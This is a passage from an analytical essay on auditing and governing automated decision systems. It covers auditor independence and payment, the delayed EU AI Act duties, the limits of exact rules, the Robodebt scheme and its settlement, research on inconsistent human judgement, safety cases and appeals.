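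We shouldn't read too much into the zeros, however. Without monitoring or independent audits, the chance of evidence in this example is about 18%. Adding 0.42 would raise that to about 60%, more than tripling the vendor's exposure, which is a lot to expect from auditors. Adding 1, as in the third row, gives about 118%, so D can't be an ordinary probability. Burnat and Davidson call the total an index.

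The most important assumption behind this result is that customers consider only auditability when they decide whether to buy, even though they can see how harmful the system is. If lenders refused to buy harmful systems, the vendor would have a commercial reason to improve them even without penalties. The model also leaves out reputation, so R in the earlier inequality is zero.

The size of the penalty matters just as much. The example sets the penalty equal to the harm, even though the vendor usually escapes it. If the penalty were about 3.3 times as large, the vendor would remove all the harm, even with locked-in customers and no independent audits. Regulators can't always raise penalties that far, because a small vendor may be unable to pay and a court may find the amount disproportionate.

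Burnat and Davidson present the numbers as an illustration, and nobody has fitted the model to real vendors. Its general prediction, that locked-in customers monitor less and get worse systems, is plausible but needs testing. New York's results were in one way worse than the model predicts, because employers could often use a tool without publishing anything. In the model, every vendor that sells a system reaches at least the visible minimum.

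### Which remedies work, and when

In the model, independent audits work no matter how expensive it is to switch vendors, because they don't depend on the customer. But the auditors need real access, and somebody has to penalise the vendor for what the auditors find. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can itself become a ceremony, in which case it adds almost nothing to D.

Making it easier to switch vendors, for example by letting customers take their data and settings with them, reduces harm only if customers suffer from the harm and can detect it. If the customer in the same equations bears a tenth as much of the harm, easier switching reduces the chance of harm by about 5% instead of 27%. Hiring tools are probably closer to this case, since rejected applicants bear most of the harm and the employer may never notice it.

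A duty to report incidents gives the regulator evidence that the vendor doesn't control. The duty's value depends on the share of incidents that reach the regulator in a usable form, multiplied by the penalty that follows. When a helpline loses three-quarters of test complaints, most of that value is gone.

The fourth remedy is to make the vendor pay whenever its system causes harm, even without evidence of how the vendor behaved. This should work even where inspection is weak. Under real liability law, however, someone has to prove the harm and its cause. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025.

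American states are trying different combinations of procedural rules and liability for outcomes. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI that has a discriminatory effect as a civil rights violation, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That is much closer to liability for outcomes than New York's law. Connecticut based its law partly on New York's but dropped the bias audit, so from October 2027 employers there will mainly have to give notice. Connecticut courts may still consider evidence of testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test.

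### Who pays the auditor

The city's rule defines independence quite strictly. An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

Company accounts have posed the same problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined working for the company were on average about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, though no real fee was at stake. Bazerman and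 his colleagues concluded that most such bias is unconscious, which means that honest auditors can have it too.

The evidence is mixed. Also in 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. The likely reason is that auditors also fear lawsuits and a ruined reputation, as Andersen's collapse that year illustrates. A bias auditor has less to fear, because few people will ever discover that an impact ratio was wrong.

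The United States responded to Enron by making a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, banning auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and creating a public board to inspect auditors' work. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with others who didn't. Those who faced inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this is quite good evidence that auditors work more carefully when somebody may check them.

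| | Accounts of American listed companies | Bias audits under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Independent directors | The employer or vendor |
| Who pays | The company | The employer or vendor |
| Who provides the evidence | The company, which the auditor can refuse to approve | Usually the vendor |
| Who sees the findings | The public sees the auditor's opinion | The public sees a summary, if the employer posts it |
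| Who inspects the auditor | A public board | Nobody routinely |

The best experiment on whether auditors' reports depend on who pays them comes from pollution control, and *Null Compliance* cites it as evidence that auditors sometimes report false data. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The true figure was 59%. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system in which the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the effect came from changing how auditors were paid. But a city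 could copy the whole arrangement for bias audits by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

Changing how auditors are paid won't help if they can't inspect the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. In the city's own example, the vendor supplies the data, so an auditor would have trouble noticing if some were missing. METR had far better access when it assessed Anthropic's research, but Anthropic decided which findings the public could read.

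### The White House Accord

The largest AI companies will soon have to settle these questions. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

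All of these commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks a promise to the president but not a law. It still has something to lose, because the government is an important customer and regulator, and American law forbids companies to deceive consumers about what they have done. But companies' patchy record on the 2023 White House commitments is not very encouraging.

The deadline for hiring auditors is a nearly formal rule, since anyone who sees the contract can check whether a company signed it in time. It is also the easiest requirement to meet. The companies will hire their own auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts without agreed standards may have to negotiate the scope of the work with the client.

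In Burnat and Davidson's terms, a signed contract makes a company look more auditable, but it adds to D only if the auditor can choose the tests, see internal models and report serious problems to someone who can act on them. The government could cheaply make this more likely by asking to receive each report when the company does, and by requiring any company that dismisses its auditor to explain why publicly.

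### Postponing the AI Act

Companies can ask legislators to change a statute. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The lender's legal duties to keep logs and assign competent human overseers now start 16 months later than planned.

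The official reason is that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies were waiting to learn from them what terms such as "appropriate" accuracy mean in practice. Without them, small companies in particular would have had to pay for legal advice and might still have guessed wrong.

Critics think the EU gave in to lobbying. In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the European Commission publicly ruled one out. In November it proposed a delay after all, as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. More than 120 civil society organisations called that package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

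Both accounts are probably partly right. The standards were late, but following them is optional, so the duties could have applied without them. Burnat and Davidson also cite research on vendors' influence over the bodies that write these standards. Companies that want a delay therefore have some influence over the official reason for it, though that doesn't show that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

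The delay may also outlast the new dates, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a system in November 2027 could keep using it for years without the provider ever having to meet those requirements. The new dates are at least fixed, whereas the Commission first proposed linking them to the arrival of the standards. If the standards are late again in 2027, the duties will still apply unless the EU passes another law to postpone them.

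## What judgement does that thresholds and records cannot

Applicants can lose something that no inspector would record as a breach, even if the EU's duties take effect on time, inspectors visit the lender often, and the lender follows every rule, with accurate error estimates, alert reviewers and complete logs. Stronger enforcement wouldn't help them, because the loss comes from governing by exact rules alone.

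### What the lender's rules leave out

Some relevant facts have no field on the form. Suppose a loan applicant's file shows four missed credit card payments, but not that her former partner took out the card in her name. The lender can add a field for debts that somebody else ran up, which will help the next person in her position but not a man who missed payments because his employer went bankrupt owing him three months' wages. A box for "anything else" would collect both explanations, but a mechanical procedure can't weigh either until somebody reads it.

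Following a rule can also defeat its purpose, as Fuller's example of the memorial truck showed. Suppose that, to prevent identity fraud, the lender asks for three months of bills from one address. A customer of twenty years, whom the branch staff know by sight, loses her house in a fire and needs a loan for the deposit on a flat. Nobody doubts who she is, but she has no bills from her new address. A manager with the power to waive the rule could help her in minutes.

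An applicant who is refused a loan also needs a reason she can dispute. The lender could write that her score was 412 and the minimum is 430, which is accurate but gives her nothing to reply to. If it wrote that it had treated her income as unstable because two employers paid her, she could answer that she had held both jobs for six years. Either letter would satisfy a rule that requires a reply within 30 days.

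No rule or log entry prompts the lender to reconsider its aim. If the system predicts only whether people repay, a man who meets every instalment by skipping meals counts as a success, and the system will learn to approve more people like him. Someone has to ask whether repayment is the right thing to predict. A system's role can also change without anybody deciding to change it. *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 opinion piece by Erpenbach, gives the example of a model that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank them, while the original approval stays on file. Erpenbach proposes that boards regularly check whether each system still does the job they approved. She offers no data, but the check would take little effort.

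Finally, people who feel answerable for a result do things no checklist requires. A reviewer at the lender notices that three refused applicants work for the same school and suspects the system is misreading the school's payroll data. R1 only requires her to decide the three cases, but she also phones the data team, even though the call lowers her count of cases per hour.

Close control may weaken this sense of responsibility. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player chose how many points to give another, who could first impose a minimum. Players gave 17.5 points on average when the other player imposed a minimum of 10, and 23 when the other player chose not to. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and others repeated the experiment in 2012 and also found that control reduced what players gave voluntarily, but usually by too little to cancel its benefit. The lender should therefore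 expect its rules to reduce goodwill somewhat, but it has no reason to expect reviewers to stop caring.

### Power and the audit society

Being checked can also change an organisation's daily work. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting in London, examined the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He wanted to know how it affected the organisations being audited.

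An auditor can't watch every lesson or operation, and often couldn't judge one. The organisation therefore writes procedures, keeps records and appoints people to check them, and the auditor examines this system instead of the work. A good audit result then shows that the system operates as described. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Staff may produce the paperwork for the auditor and carry on as before, or they may reorganise the work around whatever is easiest to audit. At the lender, reviewers might fill in their reasons from a template at the end of the day, or spend their time on cases that produce tidy files.

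Auditing kept growing even though critics had long complained of such effects. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) suggests that people who produce audit trails every day come to treat the figures as simple facts, and then extend the method to new areas. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) presents this model as an answer to critics of the book. Power (2019) also concedes that auditing can strengthen the values it measures. Hospital managers, for example, could not manage the cost of a patient's care until accountants found a way to record it. Similarly, nobody at the lender is likely to worry about self-employed people being wrongly refused until somebody counts the cases.

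There is some evidence for drift, but it is uneven. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that analyses DNA evidence in criminal cases. It argues that a loosely designed auditing standard can make matters worse, because auditors can miss the standard's purpose but still claim to comply with it, which gives their audit credibility.

Surgical checklists provide a better test, because researchers counted deaths as well as paperwork. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short safety checklist. Ontario, Canada, then made its hospitals report whether they used one. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that 101 hospitals there reported using it in nearly all operations, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. The hospitals' compliance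 figures don't show whether the checklist does less than the first study suggested, since that study had no comparison group, or whether some surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks, as Power would predict.

The factories in Gujarat described earlier, however, polluted less once their auditors had reason to be honest. The risk of drift therefore depends on what auditors look at. It is probably greatest when they see only the organisation's own records, and smaller when they sometimes take their own measurements, for example of a factory's smoke.

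### Robodebt

All five losses occurred in Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme mentioned earlier for its coding errors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. Most of this account relies on the commission's overview, as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Australians on benefits had to declare their income every fortnight, and the law based each payment on their earnings in that fortnight. Employers reported each person's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures and picked out about 20,000 suspicious files a year. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

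Under Robodebt, a computer made the comparison, and the person had to explain any discrepancy online. If she did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system usually spread the total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging. If the average was too high for the benefit she had received in any fortnight, the system recorded a debt.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half with no income and receives a benefit. She declares everything correctly. If her employer reports only the yearly total, averaging gives

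```
13 × 1,000 / 26 = 500 dollars a fortnight
```

The system now treats her as having earned 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If she could earn 150 dollars before losing any benefit, and lost 50 cents for every dollar above that, her false debt would be

```
13 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = 2,275 dollars
```

The department also added a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $2,502.50. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide.

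To show that she didn't owe the money, she had to prove what she had earned up to five years before. This reversed the usual burden of proof, which would have required the government to show that she owed it. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers no longer existed. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters to push people online, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Many former claimants had moved and never received a letter.

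Warnings came from inside and outside the government.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was lawful | Sent Cabinet a proposal that didn't mention averaging |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact | Launched the scheme in 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots |
| December 2016 | The main body for welfare charities wrote to the minister about false debts | Defended the scheme and attacked critics in the media |
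| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, asked about its legality | Supplied a weak new legal opinion and a false explanation of the old one |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts that relied on averaging | Corrected those debts and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | Never asked for the final version |
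| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no legal basis for it | Sought a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, agreed | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach, a Federal Court judge, also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis, and criticised the bodies that should have stopped the scheme as ineffective.

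### What the rule caused and what officials chose

In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff used the same tax data to record debts when people didn't respond. Staff applying the rule made the same mistake, so automation didn't create it.

Automation did make the mistake much bigger. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and the system that replaced them sent 20,000 letters a week. Automation also removed the person who might have noticed that the claimant was a student. According to a whistleblower quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already provided.

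The need for exact inputs probably contributed too. The program required a figure for every fortnight and the tax office had only totals, so dividing the totals was the easiest way to get one. Once the system had stored the result, officials treated it as the person's actual income.

However, the law that Robodebt failed to follow was already precise. It based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and a program could have enforced it with a rule such as "record no debt without evidence of income in each fortnight concerned". That rule would have blocked most of the false debts.

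Officials and ministers chose to go without that protection. They decided who had to prove what, and to continue after each warning. The senior officials in charge measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to the commission's report as quoted by Self Employed Australia. Both were easy to count, but nobody counted the wrong debts. The pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

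The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* helps separate deceit from error. The Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, and found too little admissible evidence to refer either of the two for prosecution.

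The Ombudsman's 2017 report also fits Power's argument. The Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules and concluded that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", which ministers cited for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The report would have been far less useful to them if he had tested the rules on an individual case, such as a student with a summer job.

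On this evidence, formalisation explains much of Robodebt's scale and why people struggled to reach anyone who could help, but officials' choices explain why it began without legal authority and lasted four years.

### How inconsistent human judgement is

Discretion also failed in Robodebt. Ministers, lawyers and the Ombudsman were all free to look beyond the program's rules, but they used that freedom badly or not at all. Even conscientious people with no reason to hide anything disagree with each other a great deal.

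In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical case files to 50 American federal judges. The proposed sentences for one man convicted of extortion ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues (2007) found similar differences in real asylum decisions. In one Miami court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-authors write that a single judge also treats similar cases differently from one day to the next.

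Some of the differences are racial. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2018) studied defendants in Miami and Philadelphia whom bail judges came close to detaining but released. The white defendants in this group were more likely to be rearrested than the Black defendants, which suggests that judges required Black defendants to pose a lower risk before releasing them.

In a famous 2011 study, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session, so the study isn't reliable evidence that hunger made the judges harsher. The case against discretion doesn't depend on it, because the studies of sentencing and asylum are strong enough.

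Disagreement shows that some decisions must be wrong, but not that a computer would do better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) tested whether one would, using bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decided whether a defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court, and the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from past cases.

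Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers therefore relied on two facts: some judges are stricter than others, and chance largely determines which judge hears a case. They started with the people lenient judges had released, because they could observe how those people behaved. They then let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, until the share in jail matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results.

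In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without more missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk.

The researchers trained another model to imitate the judges. It reproduced their usual habits but not their responses to what they saw in the courtroom, and its decisions were better than theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges mistake noise for signal. If the lender's reviewers are like these judges, the extra facts they notice, which no form records, could make their decisions worse on average.

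But this was a simulation, and real judges may ignore an algorithm, as those in Kentucky increasingly did. A judge may also have reasons that a prediction leaves out, such as keeping a single parent with her children. The researchers say the algorithm's value depends on correctly specifying what the decision is for. An average also doesn't show that nobody should ever make an exception. The fact that the woman's partner ran up debts in her name is relevant, and it is much easier to verify than a defendant's manner in court.

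Human discretion isn't clearly fairer than algorithms in lending. Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers in America paid higher mortgage rates than others whose loans carried the same risk. At online lenders, which rely more on algorithms, the gap was about the same for one large class of mortgages and smaller for another.

Besides the certainty and protection from favouritism that Kennedy described, exact rules give people grounds for appeal. An applicant can point to a rule that the lender broke, instead of arguing with someone's impression of her. Australian tribunal members could cancel Robodebts largely because the law clearly referred to actual income. If the law had required officials to recover whatever seemed reasonable, the claimants would have had a much weaker case.

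### Rules that people may depart from

One way to keep these advantages is to write each rule's purpose beside it and let a named person depart from the rule if she records why. The lender's rule about bills could be accompanied by its purpose, preventing identity fraud, and a manager could waive it if she writes down how else she knows who the customer is. A program can check that she wrote something, and an auditor can read a sample of these explanations.

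The best evidence on how such rules affect consistency comes from American federal sentencing. Guidelines that took effect in 1987 gave judges a range for each case and required them to give reasons for departing from it. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith found that the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% before the guidelines to 11% afterwards. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and Crystal Yang found that differences between judges then roughly doubled. Judges still had to give reasons, so a duty to record reasons evidently restrains people less than a binding rule does. These studies measured how consistent the sentences were, not whether they were just.

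Whether overruling a formal recommendation improves decisions seems to depend on who does it. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that gave managers a test for choosing new staff. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in an American child protection service, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could see information about the family that didn't depend on the faulty score.

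The lender can find out which of these its managers resemble by comparing loans made under waivers with ordinary loans. It should compare managers who refuse the same share of applicants, because a manager who simply approves more people will make fewer wrong refusals and more bad loans.

A comply-or-explain duty applies the same idea to a whole organisation. Since the 1990s, companies listed in Britain have had to follow a code on matters such as independent directors, or tell shareholders why they don't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that more of them complied over time, but that many of those that didn't gave a stock phrase as their explanation. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest. So the flexibility was valuable,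 though shareholders often did little about companies that abused it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a small duty of this kind for legal advice. A department that leaves a draft opinion unfinished would have to record that decision and the reasons for it within three months of receiving the draft. Under that rule, someone would have had to write down why the department didn't want a final version of the 2018 advice. An official willing to mislead the Ombudsman might have written a false reason, but signing a false reason is riskier than leaving a draft unfinished.

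### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, so the company has to explain itself from the start. The lender might claim that its system wrongly refuses no more than 1% of creditworthy applicants in any large group. It would then have to break this into smaller claims, give evidence for each and answer the obvious objections. A regulator could challenge any step, including the choice of 1%, so the process involves judgement.

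Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and no British platform has had a comparable disaster since. Such disasters are rare, and other safety rules changed at the same time, so this is weak evidence that safety cases work.

The evidence of how a safety case can fail is clearer. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the deaths,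 but the method depended on people expecting to find hazards.

With AI, even a careful reader may be unable to check the argument. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports safety cases as a framework for AI governance, distinguishes what satisfies the law from what an independent verifier can confirm. It describes an "audit gap" where the evidence for a claim requires more access than a verifier can obtain. Special access arrangements may or may not close this gap. For example, if the lender claims that its model never uses applicants' addresses to infer their ethnicity, an auditor who sees only approvals and refusals has far too little access to confirm it.

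### Appeals

An applicant's best protection against a mistaken rule may be a person who can read her file and change the result. In Britain, tribunals can do this, and in recent years claimants have won around two-thirds of the hearings over the main disability benefit. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't show that two-thirds of all refusals were wrong. But many clearly were, and most people who are refused never appeal.

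Robodebt also had an appeals process. Tribunal members correctly cancelled debts one at a time, and Human Services complied with each decision while sending the same kind of notice to thousands of other people. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers seldom learned of them. Social Services was legally required to take relevant decisions into account, and Human Services should have referred the important ones to it for a possible appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing significant first-tier decisions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear route to review, and opening the business rules to independent experts.

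The lender could adopt this cheaply. Whenever a successful appeal reveals a fault that might affect others, the lender would have to search its log for similar refusals and reopen them. It could then use one applicant's unusual case to correct a rule for everyone. R3's records would be very useful for this search, if the lender still had them.

Australia is now using both rules and judgement to compensate Robodebt's victims. An earlier settlement had paid them about 112 million dollars. After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents, the victims added a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to 548.5 million dollars more, and Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered.

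Most claimants can choose between two routes. Those from whom the government collected money under a false debt can usually take a fixed $1,750 without providing any evidence. Some others can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone who thinks these amounts are too low can instead describe what happened to them and ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness and sets no limit on aggravated damages. The administrator will check the assessments for consistency with each other, and each claimant has 60 days to ask for a review.

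This design gives quick and equal treatment to people who want it, and attention to those whose losses don't fit a category. It is also expensive, since the government may pay up to 60 million dollars to administer 475 million in compensation. The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, so it is too early to know how consistent the assessments will be.
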